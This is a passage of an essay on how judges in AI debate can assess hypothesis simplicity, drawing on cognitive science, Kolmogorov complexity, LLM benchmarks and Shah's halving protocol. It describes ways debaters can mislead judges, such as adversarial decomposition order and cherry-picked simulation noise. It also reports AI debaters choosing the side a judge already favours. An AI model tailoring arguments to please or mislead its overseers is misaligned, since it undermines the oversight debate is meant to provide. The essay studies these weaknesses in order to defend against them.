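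Description length works similarly. Once a program has a rule that Hummel's disease always causes the other two, it can specify all three diseases by naming Hummel's. An unreliable rule shortens the description less. In a fourth experiment, Pacer and Lombrozo varied how often Hummel's led to both of the other diseases, from 18 cases out of 19 down to 18 out of 39. People chose the Hummel's explanation more often when the link was stronger, even though independent development was exactly twice as likely in every version. Again, they added a preference for simplicity to probabilities that needed no adjustment.

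Bob could take advantage of this way of counting. "The sensor switches after day 60" leaves the switch unexplained. "The sensor has a 60-day trial licence, and it switches when the licence runs out" is longer but gives the switch a cause. A judge may find the longer version more convincing, although it can't be more probable than the bare claim it contains. Lombrozo cites an example from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people thought it more likely that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations with it than that the United States would break off relations at all. Alice can reply by asking for evidence of the licence.

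Choosing an explanation can also change what people remember. In Lombrozo's study, about 7% of the aliens in the tests had the disease that caused both symptoms. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, students who chose the single disease estimated that 19% of the aliens had it, while the other students estimated 8%. Pacer and Lombrozo varied the order of the questions to test whether the choice or the memory error came first. When the frequencies did not favour Hummel's as the explanation, people who chose it remembered more evidence for it if they made the choice before estimating the frequencies. So a debate judge should keep the data in view and not rely on memory after leaning towards one side.

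Few people know that they are using simplicity. Across the four experiments, about 2% to 11% of people mentioned it when justifying their choice, while many more mentioned probability. A judge asked which hypothesis is simpler may therefore apply a different standard from the one that guides their choice of explanation. Judges in a real debate would also need to be careful readers, because the results exclude about half of the people Pacer and Lombrozo recruited, who failed questions about the instructions.

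### When people prefer complexity

People don't always favour the simpler explanation. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment in which 544 adults compared one simple and one complex explanation. The preference for simplicity was strongest when one cause competed with two causes that produced two independent effects. It was modest when the two causes together produced a single effect. With a third causal structure, people preferred the complex explanation.

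Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, note that simple explanations generally have higher priors, but complex ones often account for the data better. Suppose three faults each occur on one flight in a thousand, independently of the others. Fault X alone is then a thousand times more likely than Y and Z together. But if Y and Z together always bring the plane down, while X does so only once in 10,000 flights, a crash is ten times more likely to come from Y and Z. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) consider whether people use simplicity as a rough guide to an explanation's prior and its fit to the data when they are uncertain about them.

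In the sensor debate, a judge who has learned that detailed explanations usually fit better may wrongly give Bob credit for extra detail that does not improve the fit. Alice can prevent this by getting Bob to agree at the start that the two hypotheses fit equally well.

In *Occam's Rattle*, Bonawitz and Lombrozo asked preschool children and adults to explain an event that could have had one cause or two. Pacer and Lombrozo report that the children, like the students in the Zorg study, preferred one cause but took probabilities into account. If judges share this tendency, they are more likely to agree, but their agreement would not make their priors correct.

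### Whether language models find the simplest hypothesis

A language model could replace the human judge or advise them. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) tested whether models find the simplest explanation for a set of facts. Their puzzles describe invented kinds of things, such as dalpists and gergits, so that models can't rely on what they know about real animals. Each puzzle gives some facts about which kinds belong to which, withholds others, and asks for hypotheses that explain a list of observations. For example, if Amy, Pamela and Jerry are dalpists and all three are rainy, the best hypothesis is that all dalpists are rainy.

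Sun and Saparov score a set of hypotheses by how much work each one does:

quality = (average uses per hypothesis in the model's answer) / (average uses per hypothesis in the simplest answer).

Each step that relies on a hypothesis to explain an observation counts as one use of that hypothesis. The score is 0 if the answer does not explain every observation. In the example with real animals, the simplest answer has three hypotheses, each of which helps explain three observations. A longer answer replaces "all rodents are mammals" with separate claims about rats and squirrels and adds that all cats are hairy. Its five hypotheses have ten uses in total, an average of two, so it scores 2/3.

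Three people with graduate-level training in science or engineering chose the best of three candidate answers to each of 100 puzzles, and their choices were compared with the measure's. The measure matched the majority's choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based only on length and 33% expected from guessing. The people were told to choose concise answers, so their preference was not entirely spontaneous, but length alone was still a poor guide to which explanation they considered best.

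The seven models in the study included GPT-5.4 and o3. All of them were right more than 80% of the time on the easiest puzzles, which had one missing fact and one level of categories. On puzzles with several missing facts, every model except GPT-4o fell from above 80% accuracy to below 50% when a second level was added. Models often explained all the observations without finding the simplest explanation. Some repeated an observation as if it were a hypothesis, and others added unnecessary rules. One model correctly proposed that every gomper is rainy and then added that every dropant is rainy, which already followed from the given fact that dropants are gompers.

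Better prompts and stronger models helped, but the models were still better at explaining the observations than at explaining them simply. Training a small model on similar puzzles raised its accuracy by 11 percentage points on the easiest puzzles and by 1.5 on the hardest. Newer models may do better. A debate judge also has an easier job than these models had, because the judge only has to compare the hypotheses that the debaters supply. A model that fails to think of the best explanation may still recognise it.

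The benchmark also shows why a judge should be careful about turning simplicity into probability. The single claim "All rodents are mammals" replaces two claims about rats and squirrels. But since rats and squirrels are rodents, it implies both claims, so it can't be more probable than the two together. Sun and Saparov avoid this problem by assuming that a theory with fewer basic claims has a higher prior. That can hold if each theory is a separate way of generating the observations, as programs are under the Solomonoff prior, but not if the claims are ordinary sentences and one implies the others. Before asking a person or a model for Prior(z), the debaters should therefore state hypotheses that can't both be true, such as Alice's and Bob's predictions for day 61.

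### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge's prior includes opinions about the subject as well as a sense of simplicity. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate can correct such opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims before and after reading arguments by GPT-4o, which could cite sources. In some sessions two copies of the model debated, and in others a single copy argued for an answer that was right half the time.

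Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about 7 percentage points from debate. With a single adviser, mainstream judges lost more than 7 points, partly because the adviser talked many of them out of correct answers. Sceptics gained 5 points with a single adviser, and the small difference between that and their gain from debate could have been due to chance.

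Debate was better at protecting correct opinions than at correcting confident mistakes. Of the judges who began highly confident in a correct answer, 13% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 27% after a single adviser. Of those who were confident and wrong, debate corrected only a third. A judge who is sure that Bob's hypothesis is contrived may be just as hard to persuade, even if the licence is real.

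The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which debate improved the accuracy of human judges, also tested AI judges instructed to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when it had a true belief and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had a false one. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. A model given such instructions may be playing a role, so these results don't necessarily apply to beliefs it acquired in training. But they are a reason not to assume that a good argument will correct a model judge's bad prior.

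Using several judges helped more when the judges were people than when they were models. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate with each other gave no further improvement. So if judges have different senses of simplicity, it may be better to collect their odds separately than to ask them to agree on a prior.

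Debaters may also adapt to the judge's prior. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used 145 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. They told models that the judge held opposing views and let the models choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side the judge favored, although they were more persuasive when defending their own stated views. Similarly, a debater who knows that the judge measures simplicity by counting unexplained causes could design a hypothesis to have few of them.

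No judge in these experiments, or in the earlier debate experiments that Carro and colleagues review in 2026, was asked to decide which of two hypotheses was simpler. Researchers could fill this gap by giving judges two hypotheses that fit the same readings from real devices, withholding the later readings, and asking for odds before and after a debate. The withheld readings would show whether judges had chosen the better hypothesis and, over many cases, whether their odds were closer to the truth than 4 to 1 or 4096 to 1.

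## What can be proved about the shortest description

Even if the judge has settled on language A, so that Alice and Bob agree on how to count bits, they still don't know how simple their hypotheses are. The Kolmogorov complexity of a hypothesis is the length of its shortest program, and debaters can show only the programs they have found. Alice's 8-bit program may have a shorter equivalent, and so may Bob's 20-bit program.

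### Upper and lower bounds

Alice can prove that her hypothesis takes at most 8 bits by handing the judge her program. The judge counts the bits, runs the program and compares its output with the readings the hypothesis predicts. The program never stops printing, so the debaters have to agree on how many days to check, for instance 365. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) asks language models to write short programs that reproduce given data, partly because the scoring produces no false positives. The scorer can check whether a program reproduces the data without knowing the best possible answer.

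Proving that the hypothesis takes at least 8 bits is harder, because the proof has to rule out every shorter program. There are 255 strings of fewer than 8 bits, counting the empty one. Running them eliminates any that print a wrong reading, but some may run on without printing anything, and the judge cannot tell by watching whether such a program is stuck or about to print.

The exhibited length of a hypothesis is the length of the shortest program a debater has shown for it. If the exhibited lengths are 8 bits for Alice's hypothesis and 20 bits for Bob's, this proves only that their complexities are at most 8 and 20 bits. If every program has at least one bit, the true gap could be anything from 19 bits in Alice's favour to 7 bits in Bob's, so the prior odds could be anywhere from 524,288 to 1 for Alice to 128 to 1 for Bob.

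Neth says in a footnote that the Python programs in the argument about "gruesome" machines are toy examples and may not be the shortest possible.

### Why no program computes Kolmogorov complexity

One can estimate K(x) by running all programs in parallel, giving each a little more time in every round, and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This estimate can only fall, and it eventually reaches K(x). But there is generally no way to know when it has, because a shorter program may still be running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop.

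A short argument shows that no method can compute K(x) for every string x. Suppose some routine could. We could then use it to build a program P that goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is at least 1,000,000. Such a string exists because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs shorter than a million bits.

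P consists of the routine, a few instructions for the loop, and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write. If the routine is 10,000 bits long, P might be 10,100 bits long, yet it prints a string whose shortest program has at least a million bits, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a longer routine, because P could use a larger number n in place of the million. Writing n takes only about log2 n bits, so P is shorter than n bits once n is large enough. Therefore no such routine exists.

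The argument is a precise version of Berry's paradox, which concerns the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters". The phrase itself has fewer than sixty letters, so it seems to define a number that cannot be defined in under sixty letters.

### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

A proof about Bob's hypothesis alone would be enough for the judge, without a method that works for every string. But in the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin showed that such proofs do not exist for complicated objects either.

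If a computer can check proofs in a system of axioms and rules, and the system never proves a false statement about complexity, then by Chaitin's theorem there is a number L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) > L" for any particular string x. Yet the statement is true of all but finitely many strings.

The proof resembles the previous one. Let Q be a program that goes through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it finds one that ends in "K(x) > n" for some x, and then prints that x. Suppose that Q, including the proof checker, takes 10,000 bits plus a few more for n, and set n to 10,100. If the search succeeded, Q would print x, so K(x) would be less than 10,100 and the system would have proved something false. The search therefore never succeeds, so the system cannot prove that any particular string needs more than 10,100 bits.

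Records whose complexity exceeds L are easy to produce, even though the judge cannot prove that any particular record does. If the judge tosses a coin a million times, the chance that the record has a program of fewer than 999,990 bits is below 1 in 1,024, because there are more than 1,024 times as many possible records as programs that short. The judge can therefore be 99.9% sure that the record needs at least 999,990 bits, but cannot prove that it needs even 10,100. Stronger axioms can raise L, but raising it to a million would take about a million bits of axioms, for example an axiom that simply asserts the complexity of one particular record.

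To prove that her hypothesis is simpler than Bob's, Alice would normally need an upper bound on the complexity of hers and a lower bound on the complexity of his. She gets the upper bound by showing her program. For the sensor, she may also get the lower bound, because there are so few programs of 8 bits or less that someone could analyse each one. If the programs are a million bits long, no proof of the lower bound exists.

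Alice may be able to prove that one hypothesis is simpler than another without bounding the complexity of either, but this can't work for every pair. Suppose the judge could prove that each of 20,000 hypotheses in a list was simpler than the next. Complexities are whole numbers, so the last hypothesis would need at least about 20,000 bits. The judge would then have proved a lower bound that Chaitin's theorem rules out.

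### Letting the opponent look for a shorter program

Debate can test a claim about the shortest description without a proof. In the holiday example of Irving and colleagues, Alice cannot prove that Alaska is the best destination without going through all the others. But if there is a better one, Bob can win by naming it, so Alice does best by opening with the best destination she knows. Similarly, if Alice claims that Bob's hypothesis needs at least 20 bits, Bob can refute her by showing a 19-bit program for it. Bob gains from a shorter program, so he has an incentive to look for one. If he merely says that one may exist, the judge can ignore him.

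*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that comparing rival explanations requires only an upper bound on their complexity that anyone can reproduce, and it uses a language model's code length as that bound. The model, the formatting rules and the coding procedure are part of a public protocol, so the comparison is repeatable. If Alice wins, she has shown only that her hypothesis has the shorter exhibited length. How strongly this suggests that it is also simpler depends on how likely Bob was to find a shorter program if one existed.

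Complexity theory makes this more precise once programs have a time limit. Let

K^t(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) prints x within t steps }.

The claim that K^t(x) is at most n belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. The proof here is a program of at most n bits that prints x within time t, provided t is small enough that running the program counts as quick. The opposite claim, that no such program exists, belongs to coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short proofs, because a single such program would refute it.

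The claim that H1 is simpler than H2 combines the two:

there is a program p for H1 such that every program q for H2 is longer than p,

where both programs have to finish within t steps. Irving and colleagues show that a debate of two moves can settle questions of this form. Alice chooses p, Bob replies with q, and the judge runs both programs and compares their lengths. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, both show the shortest program there is and the verdict is correct, although nobody has proved a lower bound. The order of the moves does not matter, because Bob's shortest program is the same whatever Alice shows.

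The limit t excludes slow programs altogether, however short they are. Leonid Levin proposed a more gradual penalty in 1973:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log2(running time of p) }.

Kt adds one bit to a program's length for each doubling of its running time. A 100-bit program that takes a million steps therefore scores about 120 bits, the same as a 110-bit program that takes a thousand. Hernández-Orallo (2026) notes in *Artificiality's First Exam* that Kt, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, is computable, and that it measures how long a systematic search takes to find the program. Levin's search tries programs in order of this score and needs roughly 2^length × running time steps.

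If each program is limited to 1,000 steps, a computer could settle the sensor dispute by brute force. There are about two million strings of up to 20 bits, so running them all takes about two billion steps, which a laptop can do quickly. For programs of up to 100 bits, a machine that performed 10^18 steps per second would need about 80 million years. A judge in such a dispute relies on the debaters to find the short programs, and their computing power is limited too.

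### Short descriptions that nobody can find

Suppose the sensor sends a million bits that look like coin tosses. Alice says it is running a standard encryption routine on a secret 128-bit number, the seed, and sending the output. Bob says it is sending noise. If Alice is right, the record can be described in perhaps 10,000 bits, most of them for the routine. Once she shows the seed, her description is about 990,000 bits shorter than Bob's, which has to list every bit.

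Without the seed, Alice can offer almost no evidence that the record has a short description. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible seeds, and a machine that tried 10^18 per second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. She could instead claim that some seed fits, without naming it. Her hypothesis would then give the record a probability of at least 2^(−128) if some seed fits and 0 if none does, but nobody can tell which. Bob's claim that the record has no short description is false, but no realistic opponent can refute it. A debater with unlimited computing power would find the seed, so the result for unlimited debaters doesn't apply to realistic ones. Obfuscated arguments pose a similar difficulty because they contain an error that neither debater can locate.

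Finding short descriptions in general is closely tied to cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient method can usually recover an input from the output. Most of cryptography depends on such functions, although nobody has proved that they exist. In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if time-bounded complexity, K^t, is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that, for some fixed polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t(x) wrong for at least 1 in p(n) of the n-bit strings x.

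One direction of the proof uses an easily computed function that takes a program, runs it for t steps, and returns the output and the program's length. Inverting this function means finding a program of a given length that prints a given string. Trying each length in turn gives K^t, the shortest length that works. Every string can be printed by a program that lists it and is only slightly longer than the string, so random programs produce each string almost as often as coin tosses would. If one-way functions did not exist, an efficient method could therefore invert the function well enough to find K^t for nearly all strings.

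In the other direction, one-way functions make it possible to build pseudorandom generators, which expand a short seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. The long string has a short program, while a string of real coin tosses almost certainly has none. An efficient algorithm for K^t would tell them apart. (Liu and Pass had to build a special generator, because the outputs of an ordinary one are too rare among all strings to affect the average.)

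So a judge can't expect to compute these lengths efficiently unless most of cryptography is insecure. The theorem is about strings picked at random, though, so it does not imply that the shortest program for a particular hypothesis is hard to find.

Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, proves that if one-way functions exist, there is a family of strings that all have short, fast programs, but any polynomial-time method fails to find such a program for almost all of them.

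Silva also proves a bound that does not depend on one-way functions. Many search methods use only a candidate program's score, such as how much of the data it reproduces. These methods work poorly when several parts of a program have to change together before the score improves. In one of Silva's examples, k unknown choices encode a hidden binary number, and every wrong combination scores zero. A search that uses only the score needs (2^k + 1)/2 tries on average, or about 550 billion for 40 choices. But someone who looks at the first number in the output can work out each choice with a few arithmetic operations.

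Silva shows that, under certain conditions, each bit of structural knowledge built into such a search can at best halve the number of candidates left to try. If Alice knows something about how the data arose and Bob doesn't, she may show a program that Bob could not have found with the same computer.

### The seeds behind the elliptic-curve standards

In October 2026 an AI model found a short description of some numbers that had puzzled people for decades. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much web traffic, uses equations whose constants come from published standards. In 2000 the US standards institute, NIST, adopted a set of elliptic curves and published a 160-bit seed for each, from which anyone can recompute one of the curve's constants. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation.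 The best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them by scrambling a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports that the story was wrong. The seeds of the five main curves came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock. The seed of the widely used curve P-256 is the 1,842nd 20-byte block of the generator's output when it starts from the number 871,696,354. Computers count time in seconds from the start of 1970, so this number corresponds to a moment in August 1997.

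| Curve | Clock time (UTC) | Block | Bits for time and block |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139 | 38 |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026 | 43 |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842 | 41 |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688 | 42 |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136 | 41 |

The five seeds take 800 bits to write out, while the times and block numbers take 205. The new description is therefore shorter if the generator and the instructions for using it take fewer than 595 bits. In C they easily would, because the generator is part of the standard library, but a judge using a language without that library would have to count the generator's code. Five other published seeds came from the same generator, so ten seeds would share that code.

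An internal Claude model found the answer in under half an hour. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) explains that the model dismissed the joke at the start and tested 34 combinations of random number generators from the 1990s. In several seeds, the top bits of every 32-bit block were zero, a pattern typical of this generator that had a 1 in 5,810 chance of occurring by accident. The model had fewer bits to work with for the five main curves. It used a mathematical technique called lattice reduction to reconstruct the generator's internal state, then ran the generator backwards to its starting point.

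People had missed this description mainly because they guessed wrong and looked for an English sentence, not because finding it required too much computing. There are only about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, so anyone who suspected drand48 and the clock could have tried every starting time on an ordinary computer. If the agency had used a modern encryption routine with a secret 128-bit seed, even a correct guess about the method would not have been enough.

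In 2025 a debater could have claimed that the P-256 seed had no description much shorter than 160 bits. The claim was false, but a bounty open since 2023 had not produced a counterexample. A counterexample was easy to check once someone had found it. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reports that the method reproduces all 160 bits of each recovered seed, and Valsorda confirmed the result by rewriting the algorithm and running it.

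Even this description may not be the shortest. Valsorda found that the agency skipped about half of the blocks that would have given a valid curve, and nobody has worked out why. If someone discovers the rule, it might replace the block numbers and shorten the description. The seed of another curve, B-163, remains unexplained, but failing to find a short description does not prove that none exists.

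The short description also answered a suspicion that the agency had chosen the seeds to plant a weakness. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to do so that needed 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed. Valsorda calculates that someone who could pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, would have had barely 30. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) had included a prediction that finding the source of the seeds would badly damage the theory of malicious design. It did, although the source was not the sentence people had been looking for.

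### How well models find short programs

If debaters win by showing shorter programs, the result depends partly on how well they can shorten programs. The KoLMogorov Test measures this skill. Yoran and colleagues gave models short sequences of text, DNA, audio and artificial data, and asked for the shortest program that would print each one. They compared the length of the correct programs with the size of the same data compressed by gzip, a common file compressor. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, SeqCoder, on a million artificial examples.

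| Data | GPT-4o: correct programs | GPT-4o: length relative to gzip | SeqCoder: correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 54.2% | 1.94 | 0.0% |
| DNA | 50.3% | 1.73 | 0.0% |
| Audio (main features only) | 83.8% | 1.33 | 0.1% |
| Artificial sequences | 44.7% | 1.65 | 92.5% |

GPT-4o's correct programs were longer on average than the gzip files for every kind of data. Yoran and colleagues read a sample of correct programs by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 and found that more than 95% of those for natural data simply repeated the input. Hernández-Orallo reports the same behavior in a later test, SuperARC. SeqCoder's programs for artificial sequences were only 0.56 times as long as the gzip files, but the model failed almost completely on natural data.

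GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and later models are better at writing short programs. *CodeGolf Bench* (Padwal, 2026) compared nine models from early 2025 with people who play code golf, in which programmers compete to solve problems in the fewest characters. With the best of ten attempts counted for each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about the 71st percentile among human solutions. But its first attempt worked only 38% of the time in Python and 25% in C++.

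Hernández-Orallo designed a test meant to stay hard as models improve. The examiner generates a sequence from a rule written in English, and so knows a short description that the model has to discover. A language model's code length measures the length of the rule, and a version of Levin's Kt measures its difficulty. The test rejects any sequence that has two equally good continuations. For example, after a, b, b, c, c, the rule "the nth letter n times" predicts another c, but "one a, then every letter twice" predicts d.

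Twelve models did worse as the difficulty in bits rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Models that scored well on other benchmarks also tended to do well here. The examiner could still certify problems across a range of about 190 bits that was too hard for the strongest model, GPT5Sol. A model with only 14 billion parameters could check the answers, which is encouraging for debates with a weak judge.

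Specialised search programs can do well without a language model. Silva built one that found a generating program for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, though many of the sequences were duplicates and it solved only 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones. It found a 74.5-bit program that generates the first 500 bits of a chaotic pattern called Rule 30. Silva accepts a program if it is shorter than the data it explains and correctly predicts a part of the sequence that the search has not seen, even without proof that it is the shortest. A debate judge could use the same test to reject programs that merely store the data. For the sensor, though, Alice's and Bob's programs could both pass until day 61.

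In a close debate, differences in skill could decide the verdict. Suppose the shortest programs for two hypotheses are both 100 bits long, but the shortest Alice finds for hers is 103 bits and the shortest Bob finds for his is 115. Alice leads by 12 bits, or 4096 to 1, although the hypotheses are equally simple. The judge could have the debaters swap hypotheses and search again, then keep the shortest program found for each. That would correct for a difference in the debaters' skill, but a short program may still be easier to find for one hypothesis than for the other. SeqCoder's results show how much the same model can vary from one kind of data to another.

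The judge could also measure the debaters' skill beforehand by giving them strings generated by programs of known length. If the programs they find are typically 15 bits longer than the originals, a 12-bit lead in the debate means very little. The practice strings would need to resemble the hypotheses in dispute, and even if Alice matched the original length on every one, that would not help her find the seed behind a million encrypted bits.

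## Splitting a simplicity claim into smaller claims

Alice's 8-bit program fits on one line, but a hypothesis about an economy or a disease could fill a library, as could the background text z in Christiano's proposal for learning the prior. Nobody could read a text that long and judge how plausible it is as a whole. Recursive debate looks well suited to claims about the simplicity of such texts, because the total description length is the sum of the lengths of the parts, and Irving and colleagues expect zooming in on one part to work perfectly for sums.

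If both debaters have written out their programs, a claim about which is shorter doesn't need to be split, because a computer can count a billion bits in seconds. Splitting matters for lengths that nobody can simply count, such as the length of the shortest description, or −log2 Prior(z), the number of bits needed to encode a text z under a person's own sense of plausibility.

### Why counting primes works

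There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about all the numbers below 2^100 takes 100 rounds. The fastest algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need about a million billion (2^50) steps.

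The method works because counting primes has properties that descriptions don't always have. The two halves share no numbers, so their counts add up to exactly the count of the whole, and if the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too. A wrong count is off by at least one, so the error never becomes too small to see. Whether 15 is prime doesn't depend on the other numbers, so the judge can test it without knowing anything else about the debate.

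### The chain rule for description lengths

Let K(y | x) be the length of the shortest program that prints y when it can read x. For strings x and y of n bits, the chain rule says that

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x), up to an error of order log n bits.

It also holds with x and y swapped, which is why mathematicians call it symmetry of information. *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information* (Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues, 2023) splits it into an easy half and a hard half.

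The easy half is that the two parts together describe the pair. One program prints x, a second reads x and prints y, and a few more bits mark where the first program ends. If Alice shows a 300-bit program for x and a 200-bit program that turns x into y, she proves that the pair takes at most about 500 bits. She can do the same with a thousand parts, so upper bounds on the parts add up to an upper bound on the whole.

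It is harder to show that no description of the pair is much shorter than the shortest description of x plus the shortest description of y given x. Suppose a program of m bits outputs the pair. Someone who has x can run every program of up to m bits and list all the strings that these programs pair with x. If the list has about 2^k entries, about k bits are enough to pick out y. There are only about 2^m programs, so at most about 2^(m−k) strings can have that many partners, and about m − k bits are enough to pick out x. Describing x and then y therefore takes about k + (m − k) = m bits, the length of the program for the pair.

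Lower bounds don't add up in the same way unless the second one is a bound on K(y | x). Suppose x is a record of 300 coin tosses and y is a copy of it. Each needs about 300 bits, but so does the pair, and adding the two lower bounds would give 600. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* measures the overlap as

I(x; y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

which is about 300 bits here. So if Bob wants to show that Alice's hypothesis is long, he can't give each chapter to a different judge and add up the results. Each judge has to say how long a chapter is for someone who already has the earlier ones. Once the lengths are large, Chaitin's theorem also prevents Bob from proving any of these lower bounds.

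### When the order of splitting matters

The proof of the hard half searches through every program, which takes too long for a debate about programs with a time limit. Under such a limit, the chain rule can fail. Let x be a secret 128-bit number and y = f(x), where f is a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output. If the debaters describe x first, they need 128 bits for x and a few more for the instruction to apply f. If they describe y first, its shortest fast description may again be x and the instruction, at about 128 bits. But no fast program can recover x from y, so describing x next may take nearly 128 more bits, and the same pair then seems to take about 256 bits.

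Hirahara and colleagues prove more generally that one-way functions exist if and only if a time-limited version of the chain rule fails for a noticeable share of the pairs that some efficient process produces. For Levin's Kt, which also counts running time, the chain rule's failure doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, credit this result to Ronneburger in 2004 and report a recent extension to programs that use randomness.

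A debater could use this to make an opponent's hypothesis look longer by insisting on a bad order. The judge can guard against this by letting each debater choose the order for their own hypothesis and keeping the shortest total, since the programs shown in any order give a valid upper bound.

It might also help to let the debaters supply hints. Goldberg and colleagues study programs that may guess, provided that every guess leads to either the right output or a report of failure. A short, fast program of this kind can get from y to x by guessing x and checking that f(x) = y. In a debate, one of the debaters could provide the guess, so the one-way function would no longer break the chain rule. For versions of this measure that also allow randomness, Goldberg and colleagues prove that the rule holds for most pairs from any efficient source. They also show that it probably fails for some pairs,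 since otherwise a hierarchy of complexity classes that most theorists believe to be infinite would collapse.

### Shah's halving protocol

With a person's prior, the chain rule is exact. If z1 and z2 are the two halves of a text, then

P(z) = P(z1) × P(z2 | z1),

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of bits. Rohin Shah proposed a debate on this basis in an exchange with Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 debate paper. Irving, Shah and Hubinger (2022) published the exchange as *Learning the smooth prior*. In Shah's example, Alice and Bob disagree about how probable a long text is.

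| Claim | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 10^−13 (43.2 bits) | 10^−13 (43.2 bits) |
| Second half, given the first | 10^−17 (56.5 bits) | 10^−11 (36.5 bits) |
| Whole text | 10^−30 (99.7 bits) | 10^−24 (79.7 bits) |

They agree about the first half, so the whole difference of 20 bits, or a million to one, is in the second. They split that half and continue until they disagree about a single sentence. For a text of a thousand sentences, this takes about ten rounds. Alice might then say that "a husky is a type of dog" has a probability of 0.99 given the rest of the text, because that is its probability by itself and nothing else in the text changes it. Shah expected the rest to be a fairly standard debate.

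*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that probabilities as low as 10^−30 are normal for a text. If a text makes a thousand independent statements, each with a probability of 0.99, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. With about 6,900 such statements, the chance falls to 10^−30. The judge should therefore draw conclusions only from the difference between two totals.

Halving works well if one sentence accounts for most of the 20 bits, because Alice then has to defend a probability near one in a million for a sentence that Bob considers almost certain. If the difference is instead spread evenly over a thousand sentences, each accounts for 0.02 bits, so Alice says 0.976 where Bob says 0.99. Few people could tell which is right, so the outcome would be random even though the debaters' overall probabilities differ by a factor of a million.

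Irving and colleagues found a similar problem with simulations. Debaters can split a long simulation by stating what it looks like halfway through, but only if it involves no randomness. If each step is noisy, a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. For example, no single toss looks suspicious in a run of a thousand heads. An honest opponent can sometimes expose this by pointing to a total, such as the number of heads, that random tosses would almost never produce. Irving and colleagues doubt that such a total always exists, and they leave open how to debate random simulations in general.

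### One sentence, given all the others

At the end of Shah's protocol, the judge looks at one sentence, but the debaters disagree about its probability given the rest of the text. By the chain rule, the disputed number is

P(z_i | z_1, …, z_(i−1)),

where z_i is the disputed sentence and the others are those that come before it. (Shah conditions on the later sentences as well.) The final claim is therefore not small, because the judge would have to take a library into account to assess it. By contrast, a judge who tests whether 15 is prime can forget the other numbers.

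Irving objected that the protocol seems to assume a solution to this problem. The debaters do the halving and ask a person about only one or two statements at the end. If these answers are enough to reconstruct P(z), judgments about pairs of statements must determine the probability of the whole text.

Shah replied that the last step needs more debate, in which the rest of z serves as a large document that the debaters can quote. If Alice claims that nothing else in z matters, Bob can refute her with a single quotation, such as a passage on page 400 that defines "husky" as a kind of voice. This makes the last step manageable when one or two passages matter. But if five hundred passages each make the sentence slightly less likely, the debaters can't show their combined effect with a few quotations.

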